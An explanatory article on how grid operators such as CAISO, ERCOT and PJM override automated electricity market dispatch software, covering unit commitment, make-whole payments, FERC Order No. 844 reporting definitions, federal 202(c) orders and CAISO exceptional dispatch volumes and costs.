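# Operator overrides and manual interventions in automated electricity market dispatch

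## How software dispatches an electricity market

In automated dispatch, optimisation software decides which power stations run in a wholesale electricity market and how much each one produces. Supply on a grid has to match demand from second to second, and the software recalculates the cheapest way to meet demand every few minutes. Operators in the control room can change the software's inputs, block its results or give power stations their own orders, and any such act is an override.

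Human operators work for the grid operator, which runs the transmission system and, in the United States cases, the wholesale market too. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) covers most of California, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) covers most of Texas, and PJM covers a region from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois. Dispatch is automated because these systems are so large. Every five minutes, the ERCOT market coordinates more than 1,250 generating resources and the flows on over 54,100 miles of line, according to Potomac Economics' *2024 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2025).

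### Commitment and dispatch

Commitment is the decision to start a generating unit or keep it running. Dispatch sets the output of units that are already running. Both calculations start from bids, in which a unit's owner states a price for its energy and, where relevant, the costs of starting up and of running at minimum load. Minimum load is the lowest output at which the unit can operate stably.

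Dispatch is the simpler problem, and Aristidou (2022) gives its standard form in a set of university lectures. Let Pᵢ be the output of unit i in megawatts (MW) and Cᵢ(Pᵢ) the hourly cost of producing it. With n units, the software picks the outputs that

minimise C₁(P₁) + C₂(P₂) + … + Cₙ(Pₙ)

while respecting three sets of conditions:

- Power balance: P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ = D + losses
- Unit limits: Lᵢ ≤ Pᵢ ≤ Hᵢ for every running unit i
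- Network limits: −Fₖ ≤ fₖ ≤ Fₖ for every line k

D is demand, Lᵢ and Hᵢ are the minimum load and maximum output of unit i, fₖ is the flow on line k, and Fₖ is the most that line may carry. Power spreads over every available path between two points in proportions that the network's physics determines, so the flow on one line depends on what every unit injects and every customer withdraws. Grid operators also require the flows to stay acceptable if a major line or unit fails, which is why the industry calls the calculation security-constrained economic dispatch.

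Commitment adds a switch, uᵢₜ, which equals 1 if unit i is on in period t and 0 if it is off. The software maker AIMMS expresses its effect in one line of its documentation:

uᵢₜLᵢ ≤ Pᵢₜ ≤ uᵢₜHᵢ

A unit is either off or producing at least its minimum load. This makes commitment much harder to solve than dispatch, because twenty units allow more than a million on-off combinations in a single hour. The hours also depend on one another, because a unit can change its output only so fast and, once started, may have to stay on for a minimum time. Under CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff, Section 31* (2026), the day-ahead software minimises the total bid cost of start-ups, minimum load, energy and reserves over the 24 hours of the next day.

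The software enforces some limits only up to a set cost. Under CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff, Section 27* (2026), the real-time software normally rearranges output to protect a line inside the CAISO grid only while that costs no more than $1,500 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Above that cost, it lets the modelled flow exceed the limit. People choose such thresholds, the demand forecast and the list of lines to protect, so the dispatch reflects a good deal of human judgement before any operator intervenes.

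### Locational prices

The dispatch calculation also produces the prices. A locational price is the market price at one point of the network, set by the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. CAISO builds it from four parts: energy, transmission losses, congestion and, where it applies, the cost of greenhouse gas rules. Price differences between locations usually come from congestion. Suppose the cheapest spare unit is outside a city and costs $40 per MWh, but the only line into the city is full. The next megawatt-hour in the city has to come from a local unit at $70, so the price is $70 in the city and $40 outside it.

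A unit can set the price only if its output is free to change. CAISO therefore does not let a unit set the day-ahead price when it is running at its minimum load or when an operator's instruction fixes its output. If demand rose by one megawatt, another unit would supply it, and that unit's cost is the marginal cost. As a result, an expensive unit can run for hours without its cost being reflected in the price.

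### Operating reserves

Operating reserves are capacity that a grid operator keeps available in case a power station or a line fails. *Energy and Ancillary Services Market Reforms to Address Changing System Needs* (2021), a staff paper from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), compared six of the organised markets that FERC regulates, which do not include ERCOT. All six bought reserves that respond within 10 minutes to cover the most severe single failure, and most also bought reserves that respond within 30 minutes to replenish the faster ones. A separate product, called regulation, covers the small, constant mismatches between supply and demand. CAISO sends signals to the units that provide it as often as every four seconds.

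A generating unit cannot sell energy from the capacity it holds in reserve, so grid operators schedule energy and reserves together. The price of reserves then includes the profit that the marginal unit gives up. A unit that bids $40 per megawatt-hour where energy is worth $55 gives up $15 for each megawatt-hour it holds back. ERCOT adopted this joint calculation in its real-time market only on December 5, 2025, and ERCOT (2026) projected that it would save more than $1 billion a year.

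Rules and judgement also determine how much reserve to hold. CAISO's *Day-Ahead Market* (2026), the written procedure for control-room staff, sets the requirement at the largest of three quantities: the loss from the most severe single failure, 3% of load plus 3% of generation, and an allowance for solar plants whose older inverters may trip when voltage fluctuates. If the most severe failure is the loss of imports over a transmission line, staff estimate its size from forecasts, past usage and operators' experience.

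### From the day before to the next five minutes

CAISO's sequence starts with its operators, who review power-flow studies run for four and two days ahead. By 08:30 on the day before delivery, they enter the regulation requirement and any minimum for the capacity that must be online in a particular area. They can also order a specific unit on before the market runs. From 06:00 to 09:30 they receive half-hourly test results showing whether the bids so far would cover forecast demand and reserves, and they can ask for more bids if not. Bidding closes at 10:00.

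The software then looks for areas with too little competition, cuts high bids there to a reference level, and solves the day-ahead market. This produces hourly schedules, the start-ups needed to meet them, and prices. Under CAISO's *Compliance Filing of Effective Date* (2026), these results are financially binding at day-ahead prices. On May 1, 2026, CAISO opened the day-ahead market to utilities elsewhere in the West, which ESS News, in *USA* (2026), expected to reduce wasted solar power.

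A reliability run comes next, because the day-ahead market serves the demand that buyers bid for, which may be less than customers will use. The market also accepts virtual bids, which are financial positions with no power station behind them. In this run, called residual unit commitment, CAISO compares its own demand forecast with the physical supply that cleared and secures capacity to close the gap. CAISO allows operators to accept, modify or reject the forecast and the proposed adjustments to it. If they modify the forecast, they must log the reason, the hour and the change. CAISO posts the day-ahead schedules at about 13:00, and at 15:30 staff meet to review the results and decide whether any units need instructions from outside the market.

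Real-time bidding closes 75 minutes before each hour under CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff, Section 34* (2026). An hour-ahead software run then sets the imports and exports that can change only hourly. Every 15 minutes, another run determines which quick-starting units to switch on or off, and sets schedules and prices for a 15-minute interval that begins just over half an hour later. For units that need more notice, an hourly run looks four and a half hours ahead.

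A start-up in these runs is advisory while a later run could still start the unit in time, and binding once no later run could. An operator then reviews the software's instruction and, if they accept it, it goes to the power station. The operator may also make an advisory start-up binding early.

The five-minute run does the actual dispatch. It begins about seven and a half minutes before the interval it covers, and calculation, operator review and delivery must all fit into that time. The run looks ahead through at least the next hour, but CAISO sends instructions only for the next five minutes, again after an operator reviews them. The run uses a short-term demand forecast that operators can adjust. Operators can also enter their own instructions, which the software treats as fixed.

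CAISO has two further dispatch modes. If a large unit or line trips and the next regular run would come too late, an operator can start a contingency run, which works in ten-minute steps and can release the reserves. If the regular run fails to reach a solution, the operator gets a list of available resources in order of cost and can choose from it manually. The list does not account for losses or line limits.

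Texas follows the same broad sequence, with a day-ahead market, a reliability process and five-minute dispatch. ERCOT uses reliability unit commitment (RUC) to order units to start when the market has not brought enough capacity online, or has not brought it online in the right place. CAISO's residual unit commitment has the same abbreviation but is a different process.

### Uplift and the make-whole payment

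Software can enforce only the limits that its model contains. In an overview of its 2016 work on price formation, FERC said that operators regularly commit uneconomic units for reliability or for constraints that the model omits. Voltage is a typical case. It has to stay close to its design level everywhere on the grid, and some areas need a nearby unit running to hold it there. CAISO lists a lack of voltage support among the modelling limitations that justify manual dispatch.

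A market with three units shows what an operator's order to start a unit can cost. Unit A offers 500 MW at $20 per MWh, and unit B offers 300 MW at $40. Unit C is slow to start, has a minimum load of 100 MW and costs $90 per MWh. Demand is 700 MW, and the example excludes start-up costs. The software runs A at full output, takes the remaining 200 MW from B and leaves C off. B would supply the next megawatt, so its offer sets the price at $40. An operator then starts C to support the voltage.

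| For one hour | Software's solution | After the operator starts C |
|---|---|---|
| Output of A | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Output of B | 200 MW | 100 MW |
| Output of C | 0 MW | 100 MW |
| Price | $40 per MWh | $40 per MWh |
| Production cost | $18,000 | $23,000 |
| Market revenue of C | $0 | $4,000 |
| Make-whole payment to C | $0 | $5,000 |

C's 100 MW displace 100 MW from B, at an extra $50 for each megawatt-hour, and production cost rises by $5,000. The price does not move, since B would still supply the next megawatt. (At low demand the same order can push the price down.) C earns $4,000 from the market against costs of $9,000, and no owner would follow such orders for long without compensation. The grid operator therefore covers the difference:

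make-whole payment = accepted costs − market revenue, or zero if revenue is higher

Accepted costs normally include start-up and minimum load as well as energy. CAISO calls the payment bid cost recovery, and its *Fifth Replacement Tariff, Section 11* (2026) has separate amounts for the day-ahead market, residual unit commitment and real time. Because C is slow, the payment may cover more than one hour. If C has to stay on for eight hours and nothing else changes, the payment comes to $40,000.

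Make-whole payments are a form of uplift, meaning payments on top of the market price that the grid operator recovers through charges on market participants. In a rule it proposed in 2017, FERC explained that when operators act outside the market to keep the system reliable, prices may not reflect the marginal cost of production, and some units then need extra payments to recover their operating costs. Spread evenly over 700 MWh, the $5,000 in the example adds about $7 per MWh to the visible price of $40. Buyers can hedge against the market price, but uplift charges are harder to foresee because they depend on operators' decisions. Benson's *FERC Requires Greater Transparency Regarding RTO/ISO Uplift* describes long-standing complaints from market participants about the level of these costs and how grid operators allocate them.

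The order to start C may still have been right. The cheaper solution was cheaper partly because it ignored voltage. If C was the only unit that could hold the voltage up, the $5,000 was the cost of a service that the market did not price. If a line switch or a smaller unit could have held it up, some of the money was wasted. The uplift figure is the same in both cases, so it does not show whether the money was well spent.

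### Market monitors

Judging between those cases is largely the job of the market monitor, an independent or semi-independent body that reviews a market's performance and conduct and publishes reports. Potomac Economics, a consulting firm, does this for ERCOT and reports to the Public Utility Commission of Texas. PJM's monitor, Monitoring Analytics, is also an outside firm. Its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) reproduces the rules that require it to send annual and quarterly reports to FERC, the state commissions, and PJM's board, managers and members. CAISO's monitor, the Department of Market Monitoring, is part of CAISO itself. CAISO is to consult it, if circumstances reasonably allow, before temporarily changing the penalty values the software uses to rank schedules.

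Market monitors review the record after the event and make recommendations, but they do not direct the control room. Their reports cover operators' habits as well as power companies' behaviour. Potomac Economics, ERCOT's monitor, attributed almost $1 billion of excess real-time market costs in 2024 to the way ERCOT bought and released a single reserve product. *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (McDonald, 2026), which presented the monitor's next annual review in August 2026, lists reliability unit commitment and the method for setting reserve quantities under the heading "Conservative operations".

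## What counts as an override

A count of overrides depends on which operator actions it includes. Starting unit C in the three-unit market was an obvious intervention because the software had left the unit off. Other interventions are harder to recognise. An operator can add 50 MW to the demand forecast without giving an order to any power station, or reject a recommended start-up, which only leaves a unit off.

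An override is an act by an operator on shift that changes what the market software would have decided for a given period. The comparison is with the instructions that power stations would have received if the operator had done nothing. Let x be the software's inputs and S(x) the solution it computes from them. Without an override, power stations receive S(x). An operator can change that in four ways:

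- Changing an input: the operator replaces x with x′, and power stations receive S(x′).
- Withholding or cancelling a result: the software computes S(x), but the operator stops all or part of it from taking effect.
- Issuing a separate output order: the operator fixes Pᵢ, the output of a running unit, at a level the software did not choose.
- Committing a unit outside the market: the operator sets the on-off switch uᵢ to 1 where the software would have left it at 0. The unit then runs at its minimum load or above.

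The three-unit market illustrates all four. As before, the software schedules 500 MW from A at $20 per MWh and 200 MW from B at $40, and leaves C off.

| Kind of override | What the operator does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an input | Adds 50 MW to the demand forecast | The software raises B to 250 MW |
| Withholding a result | Blocks an instruction for B to rise from 150 to 200 MW | B stays at 150 MW, and regulation has to cover the missing 50 MW |
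| Separate output order | Holds A at 450 MW to protect a line that the software does not model | B rises to 250 MW, and production cost rises by $1,000 an hour |
| Commitment outside the market | Starts C to support the voltage | C replaces 100 MW from B, and production cost rises by $5,000 an hour |

The categories overlap somewhat because CAISO's software takes an operator's instruction as fixed, so a separate order becomes an input to the next run. The distinction depends on what the operator decides. An operator who raises the forecast leaves the choice of units to the software, while one who orders a particular unit to a particular output makes that choice directly.

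The definition covers only actions by operators on shift. If it also included the bids and modelling choices that people make beforehand, there would be no unaltered solution to compare with.

### The regulator's definitions

FERC uses a narrower term, operator-initiated commitment, which covers only starting units and keeping them on. Its staff defined the term in December 2014 in *Operator-Initiated Commitments in RTO and ISO Markets*. A commitment qualified if the resource had not cleared the day-ahead or real-time market "on the basis of economics" and the commitment was not a self-schedule, meaning an owner's own decision to run. The staff added that the label implied no judgement about whether the action was appropriate or necessary for reliability, and the word override doesn't imply one either.

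That month FERC also held a workshop on operator actions. The agenda, in FERC's *Price Formation in Energy and Ancillary Services Markets* (2014), listed both adjustments to market inputs and out-of-market commitments as topics. The reports FERC later required cover only the commitments.

FERC introduced the requirement in April 2018 in *Uplift Cost Allocation and Transparency in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations*, known as Order No. 844. The order defines an operator-initiated commitment as one that a person or a program makes after the day-ahead market closes, for a purpose "other than minimizing the total production costs of serving load". FERC's original proposal used wording close to the staff paper's, and FERC said it would include units started through residual unit commitment and look-ahead software. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, replied that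 it considers costs when making those commitments, so the proposal seemed both to include and to exclude them.

FERC accepted the point. Under the final wording, a grid operator need not report a start-up that its software selected as the cheapest way to meet a changed forecast, but it must report one made to meet a need that the software does not model. FERC expected the new wording to reduce the number of reported commitments.

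Under this test, a commitment can be "operator-initiated" even if an automated process made it without any operator being involved. But a unit that a CAISO operator orders on before the day-ahead market runs falls outside the definition because of the timing, even if the reason is voltage. XO Energy, a participant in the proceeding, told FERC that operators also have considerable discretion in the day-ahead market. A group of competitive suppliers asked FERC to include load biasing, which means manually changing the demand forecast and which CAISO calls imbalance conformance. FERC ruled such requests out of scope but left grid operators free to publish more.

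### What grid operators have to publish

Order No. 844 took effect on July 9, 2018. It does not bind ERCOT, whose market FERC does not regulate. Each of the other US grid operators must publish three monthly reports:

- total uplift in each transmission zone, by day and by category;
- total uplift paid to each resource, within 90 days of the end of the month;
- every operator-initiated commitment, with its size, zone, start time and reason, within 30 days of the end of the month.

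The categories of reasons must include at least system-wide capacity, constraint management and voltage support. The commitment report need not name the unit or the specific constraint, partly because grid operators warned that these details could expose commercial information or weak points in the network.

FERC originally proposed a reporting deadline of four hours after each commitment. CAISO replied that it compiled these reports by hand from operators' logs, and that market participants would learn more from monthly trends. XO Energy argued that even a four-hour delay could be too long for a trader who wanted to bid in response. FERC settled on a monthly deadline, so the reports are useful for studying operators' habits but of little help for same-day trading.

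The order makes one kind of input change more visible. Each tariff must list the penalty factors for transmission limits, which are cost thresholds like CAISO's $1,500 per MWh, and describe any procedure for changing them temporarily, including notice to the market. Potomac Economics told FERC that it had seen grid operators raise these factors when an overload was unusually serious and lower them to reduce congestion prices.

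FERC dropped a further proposal about who pays for real-time uplift. Some grid operators charge it to participants whose real-time position deviates from their day-ahead schedule. FERC had wanted them to charge only those whose transactions could reasonably be expected to have caused the uplift. According to Brooks's news report on the order, grid operators would have sorted deviations into "helping" and "harming" and charged for the net harm.

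Many commenters liked the principle but doubted that it would work. Exelon cited the severe cold of early 2014, when PJM ran expensive generators for reliability and high prices attracted imports from neighbouring regions. The imports helped to meet demand but also lowered prices, so PJM had to pay its own generators more uplift. Exelon's example is a strong objection because the same imports were both helpful and costly. FERC ultimately made no rule on how grid operators divide uplift costs.

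### Where operators get the authority

The duty to intervene comes from the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Once FERC approves these standards, they bind grid operators throughout the contiguous United States, including Texas. Standard TOP-001 requires transmission operators and balancing authorities, which keep supply and demand equal within an area, to maintain reliability by acting themselves or issuing operating instructions. Standard IRO-001 places a similar duty on reliability coordinators, which oversee wider regions. CAISO, ERCOT and PJM act in all three roles.

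A power station must follow an operating instruction unless it physically cannot or doing so would breach safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Neither standard makes the duty to act depend on cost. An operator who sees a line heading for a dangerous overload must act even if the software has found a cheaper arrangement.

Market rules determine how such an order fits into the market and what the power station earns. CAISO's tariff permits exceptional dispatch, its name for a commitment or output instruction that an operator issues outside the market solution. ERCOT's protocols, its equivalent of a tariff, permit reliability unit commitment. The make-whole payment to unit C would depend on such rules, since the NERC standards contain no payment terms.

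Under the exception for regulatory requirements, a plant that has reached a limit in its air permit has grounds to refuse an instruction, however urgent the need. But Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the Secretary of Energy to order temporary generation in an emergency, even where it conflicts with environmental rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes an order that the Department of Energy issued during a Texas heat wave in September 2023. The order covered four hours on each of two days and allowed one coal unit and 16 gas units to exceed their pollution limits if reliability required it.

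### Hard cases

Under this definition, approving a start-up that the software recommends is not an override, because the power station receives the instruction it would have received anyway. Rejecting the recommendation or starting a different unit is an override. Counting approvals would also make the number of overrides meaningless, because CAISO's five-minute market produces 288 sets of instructions a day, all subject to operator review.

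Overrides are harder to define at PJM, which told FERC that it had no automated commitments, only applications that suggest units to operators, who do further analysis before deciding. If the software offers several suggestions, it may be impossible to say which one it "would have decided" on. FERC avoided this problem by looking at the process behind the suggestion. If that process did not minimise total production cost, PJM has to report the commitment, even though a person made the final decision. The best available baseline for counting overrides is the recommendation the operator had on screen, but it can be used only if PJM keeps a record of it.

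Software can also block its own results when they fail an automatic check. This is not an override because no operator has acted, although a person chose the threshold earlier. If an operator releases the blocked result or changes the threshold during the shift, that counts as an override.

Orders to test a new plant count as overrides because an operator sets an output that the software did not choose. CAISO's tariff lists testing before commercial operation among the purposes of exceptional dispatch. But these orders do not show that the software made a mistake. Overrides could rise sharply in a year when many new plants connect, even if operators trust the market's results as much as before. The total should therefore include test orders, with the reason recorded so that readers can exclude them.

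Suppose an operator adds the same 500 MW to the forecast every evening as solar output falls. This is an override, even though it is predictable, because the software would otherwise have used the lower figure and produced a different dispatch. If engineers later built the 500 MW into the forecast itself, recorded overrides would fall to zero while the dispatch stayed the same. A falling count can therefore mean that engineers have built the operators' usual adjustment into the software, whether or not that adjustment was a good one.

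### Federal orders that keep a plant open

Since May 2025, the Department of Energy has used the same section 202(c) differently. Its *2025 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2025) lists a May 23 order to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan available, issued just before the plant was due to close. The department later issued similar orders for six more plants and has kept renewing them, usually for about 90 days at a time. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the grid operators concerned had asked for any of these orders.

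| Plant | First order | Latest order runs to |
|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell, Michigan | May 2025 | February 12, 2027 |
| Eddystone, Pennsylvania | May 2025 | February 18, 2027 |
| Centralia, Washington | Late 2025 | December 11, 2026 |
| R.M. Schahfer, Indiana | Late 2025 | December 18, 2026 |
| F.B. Culley, Indiana | Late 2025 | December 18, 2026 |
| Craig, Colorado | Late 2025 | December 25, 2026 |
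| Stanton, Florida | June 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the end dates are in the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). The two newest renewals are in EconoTimes' *Energy Department keeps Pennsylvania power units available through winter* (2026) and, for the Florida plant, Carroll's *U.S. DOE* (2026).

An order of this kind is not an operator override, because it comes from outside the control room and changes which plants the software can choose from. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), the Campbell order of November 2026 requires the plant to be "available to operate" and directs MISO to use economic dispatch, so the software can still leave the plant off.

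Output figures show that plants kept available do not always run. Of the six plants that received orders in 2025, two produced no electricity in the first quarter of 2026, according to *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* (Howland, 2026). Keeping a plant available still costs money, and Campbell's owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping that plant open, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026).

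The legal basis of these orders is in dispute. On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit rejected the first Campbell order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. It held that section 202(c) applies where a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. Michigan's regulator and MISO had both approved the plan to close and replace the plant. The department still issued a seventh Campbell order on November 13. A coalition led by West Virginia has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*.

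Orders that grid operators request during heat waves and storms bear more directly on dispatch. On October 12, 2026, for example, the department directed PJM to run specified units as needed for reliability. It also authorised PJM to call on backup generators as a last resort before declaring the highest level of energy emergency, or during one. An override occurs only if a PJM operator uses this authority to run a unit that the software would have left off, so the number of orders does not show how often overrides happened. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how much grid operators have used backup generators.

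### How the count changes with the definition

The effect of the definition is easiest to see on a single invented day.

| Event | Operator override | 2014 staff definition | Order No. 844 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator orders a unit on for voltage before the day-ahead market runs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operator starts a unit for voltage after the day-ahead market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator approves a least-cost start-up from the real-time market | No | No | No |
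| Operator rejects another such start-up | Yes | No | No |
| Operator adds 500 MW to the forecast for three hours | Yes | No | No |
| Operator orders a running unit to reduce output | Yes | No | No |
| Operator starts a new plant for a test after the day-ahead market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated process starts a unit after the day-ahead market for a need outside the market model | No | Yes | Yes |
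| Software blocks its own faulty result | No | No | No |
| Plant stays available under a federal order | No | No | No |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Order No. 844 counts three events, half as many as the broad definition, and one of the three is a start-up that involved no operator. The most important omission is the forecast change. If the extra 500 MW leads the software to start another unit, that start-up is probably exempt too, because the software selected it as the cheapest way to serve the demand it was given.

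The unit of counting matters just as much. The forecast change is one act, but it affects 36 five-minute intervals, so counting every affected interval separately raises the day's total from 6 to 41.

Grid operators' own figures differ in the same way. When FERC issued its order in 2018, CAISO was publishing the daily energy from exceptional dispatches in megawatt-hours, but Brooks noted that it did not show how much came from operator-initiated commitments. MISO was publishing the number of units it had committed for each reason, with any number up to three reported as "3 or less". A large unit that runs all day adds far more to a megawatt-hour total than a small one that runs for an hour, but each adds one to a count of units.

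Counts of federal emergency orders also depend on what is counted. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* counts orders and extensions since May 2025. The Congressional Research Service counts events and finds 39 between 2000 and October 1, 2026. It treats the repeated Campbell orders as one event and the 20 orders that the Department of Energy issued for a single winter storm in 2026 as another.

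## Exceptional dispatch in California

CAISO measures exceptional dispatch in megawatt-hours, and its Department of Market Monitoring sorts the total by type, reason and cost. Units running under these orders supplied 0.41% of the load in CAISO's area in 2025, up from 0.34% in 2024, according to the department's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). These figures cover only direct orders to resources. They exclude imbalance conformance, in which operators change the demand forecast, and software instructions that operators block.

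### The three categories

A unit commitment order requires a unit to start up or stay on at minimum load. For gas plants that can run in several configurations, operators can also order a particular one. Operators issue almost all of these orders after the day-ahead market, when its results don't meet a reliability need.

The other two categories cover energy above minimum load. Energy is in-sequence if the unit's bid is below the market price, so the unit would probably have produced it anyway. It is out-of-sequence if the bid is above the market price.

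In the three-unit market, A bids $20 per MWh, B bids $40 and C bids $90, and the price is $40. An operator who starts C to support the voltage adds 100 MWh of commitment energy every hour. If the operator then raises C to 150 MW, the extra 50 MWh are out-of-sequence because C's bid is above the price. An order holding A at its full 500 MW would produce in-sequence energy. The software had already chosen that output, so the order only guarantees it, but the energy can still add to the recorded volume of exceptional dispatch.

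### How an operator issues an order

CAISO's tariff, *Section 34 Real-Time Market* (2026), groups the permitted grounds for exceptional dispatch under three headings. Operators may act in an emergency, or against a threat to the system that the software cannot deal with. They may act where the network model is incomplete or wrong, or where the software is too slow. They may also act for any of ten listed purposes, which range from testing and voltage support to switching a pumped-storage plant between pumping and generating.

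One of the ten is a failure of the market software. CAISO counted 63 market disruptions in April 2026, up from 27 in March. CAISO's *Meeting Minutes Market Update* (2026) records a call that August in which a participant asked whether CAISO would correct problems with exceptional dispatches that had followed missing market runs. CAISO replied that it would review individual cases if participants submitted the date and the affected resources.

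In its day-ahead procedure, CAISO instructs staff to use market solutions first where they can. It gives three examples of valid reasons to order a unit on before the market runs:

- Gas is scarce, and the order would make the estimate of how much gas power stations will burn more accurate.
- A transmission line will be out for several days, and one particular unit has to run in the meantime.
- A run of hot days is coming, and operators want a large unit online and stable before it begins.

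The dispatcher confirms the need with the operations manager and the market operator, and checks whether the unit is already contracted to make its capacity available. The dispatcher then tells the unit's representative about the order and its duration, enters it in a dedicated tool, and selects a code for the type of instruction. An operator must also enter the order in the market software, which treats it as fixed and does not use it to set the price.

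The recorded duration of an exceptional dispatch is how long operators need the unit or the unit's minimum running time, whichever is longer. If operators need a unit for three hours but it has to run for at least eight, the order covers eight hours. Part of the volume is therefore due to minimum running times.

Operators consider cost in most of these decisions. When they commit capacity that is already under contract, the tariff requires them to consider how effective the unit would be and its start-up and minimum-load bids. Tests are exempt because operators have to run the plant being tested, even if another is cheaper.

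### How CAISO pays for the order

A unit that an operator commits can receive bid cost recovery for its start-up and minimum load costs. This is the make-whole payment that unit C received in the three-unit market.

Energy above minimum load works differently. FERC's *Order Denying Rehearing* (2013), issued on March 8 of that year, describes the usual rule: CAISO pays the highest of the unit's bid, the locational price and the default energy bid. The default energy bid is an amount on file with CAISO that is meant to cover the unit's variable costs. For some orders CAISO ignores the unit's own bid and pays the higher of the other two, which is called bid mitigation. If Q is the energy in MWh, B the bid, D the default energy bid and P the locational price, the payment on top of the market price is:

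- without mitigation: Q × (the highest of B, D and P, minus P)
- with mitigation: Q × (the higher of D and P, minus P)

Suppose an operator orders 100 MWh from a unit that bids $75 and has a default energy bid of $60, while the price is $40. Without mitigation the top-up is 100 × ($75 − $40), or $3,500. With mitigation it is 100 × ($60 − $40), or $2,000. Changing the bid or the price gives very different results:

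| Unit's bid | Locational price | Top-up without mitigation | Top-up with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 | $40 | $3,500 | $2,000 |
| $75 | $65 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $1,000 | $40 | $96,000 | $2,000 |

In the second row, mitigation also changes the category. The market monitor compares the price with the default energy bid when a unit is subject to mitigation, so the same 100 MWh would count as in-sequence. The third row shows why mitigation exists. The only change there is that the owner has raised the bid to $1,000.

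### Volumes since 2009

FERC accepted exceptional dispatch in February 2009, shortly before CAISO launched a redesigned market. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts California ISO's Exceptional Dispatch Mechanism* (2009) reports that FERC believed CAISO would use exceptional dispatch much less often as it gained experience. FERC also required regular reports on the frequency, volume, cost and causes of these orders, partly to discourage CAISO from relying on them too much.

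In October 2012, FERC said that CAISO might be using exceptional dispatch more extensively than anticipated, and gave CAISO 12 months to report on what it had done to cut back. NRG, a power station owner, told FERC that use had quadrupled that August.

More than a decade later, volumes are below 1% of load, but they are not disappearing. Total energy from exceptional dispatch rose by about 15% between 2024 and 2025. For the part above minimum load, the annual report gives two different increases: 28% in the passage on energy and about 145% in the passage on mitigation. Only the second fits the report's other figures. This can be checked by setting the 2025 total at 100 and working backwards:

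| Type of energy | Share in 2025 | Reported change from 2024 | Implied 2024 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-load energy from commitments | 59 | −15% | 69 |
| In-sequence energy | 28 | +157% | 11 |
| Out-of-sequence energy | 13 | +116% | 6 |
| Total | 100 | +15% | 86 |

Energy above minimum load rose from about 17 to 41 on this scale, an increase of roughly 140%. If it had risen by only 28%, the 2024 level would have been 32, and the total would have fallen slightly instead of growing by 15%.

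In the table, in-sequence energy grew by 17 points, more than the net rise of 14, so the rest of exceptional dispatch fell slightly. The increase from 0.34% to 0.41% of load is therefore poor evidence that operators disagreed with the software more often in 2025.

### Why operators issue these orders

CAISO committed units mainly for voltage support in the second and third quarters of 2025, when commitment volumes were significant. These units generate or absorb reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains voltage without delivering net energy. CAISO also committed units to provide ramping capacity, address transmission problems and run tests. If a need recurs, CAISO can instead set a minimum for online capacity in the area, and the software then starts the units automatically.

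Unit testing was the most common logged reason for out-of-sequence energy and grew by 103%. Most of the growth came from new plants that had not yet entered commercial operation. These plants submit no bids, so the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring compares their default energy bids, which estimate their costs, with the market price. Their energy is out-of-sequence when the estimate is above the price. The plants had to run for their tests, so the term does not imply that an operator passed over a cheaper unit to use them.

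In-sequence energy rose sharply in the fourth quarter of 2025, and the SunZia wind plants in New Mexico produced more than 60% of that quarter's total. They connect to California over a 550-mile line designed for up to 3,650 MW, of which CAISO's share is 2,100 MW, according to CAISO's *New SunZia transmission line is a plus for reliability and affordability*. *Largest US renewable project begins generating electricity* (Storrow, 2026) reported in April that SunZia was testing its 916 turbines.

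Testing probably explains most of these orders, although the annual report does not give a reason for them. Wind has almost no fuel cost, so a wind plant under test would usually fall into the in-sequence category, while a gas plant or battery under test might not. Thompson noted in *SunZia wind reaches commercial operations* that the project began commercial operation in June 2026. If testing was the cause, these orders should have declined after that.

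CAISO's monthly reports continue the series into 2026:

| Month | Exceptional dispatch energy | Average over the month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 111,869 MWh | 150 MW |
| November 2025 | 101,920 MWh | 141 MW |
| December 2025 | 156,988 MWh | 211 MW |
| January 2026 | 156,062 MWh | 210 MW |
| February 2026 | 136,833 MWh | 204 MW |
| March 2026 | 134,011 MWh | 180 MW |
| April 2026 | 85,761 MWh | 119 MW |
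| May 2026 | 99,720 MWh | 134 MW |

Planned transmission outages accounted for a large part of the winter peak in exceptional dispatch. CAISO attributed spikes on November 22 and from December 24 to 26 to these outages. For March 2026, CAISO reported that planned transmission outages made up 45.4% of exceptional dispatch volume, unit testing 25.3% and voltage support 12.3%. It reported that volume then fell by more than a third in April and rose slightly in May.

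Operators use exceptional dispatch during line maintenance, which happens on dates CAISO knows in advance, and for tests that new plants have to pass. They also use it for voltage support, which is more like an ongoing gap in the market model. These reasons have little to do with operators distrusting the software's calculations.

### What the orders cost

The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring estimates the excess cost of exceptional dispatch at $8.4 million for 2025, compared with $8.7 million for 2024. Excess cost means payments above the market price, so it leaves out any effect the orders had on that price.

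| Excess cost | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bid cost recovery for commitments | $7.7 million | $6.2 million |
| Out-of-sequence energy | $0.94 million | $2.2 million |
| Total | $8.7 million | $8.4 million |

Total cost fell by 4% while volume rose by 15%, because most of the new energy was in-sequence and required no payment above the market price. Out-of-sequence energy made up 13% of the volume but 26% of the cost.

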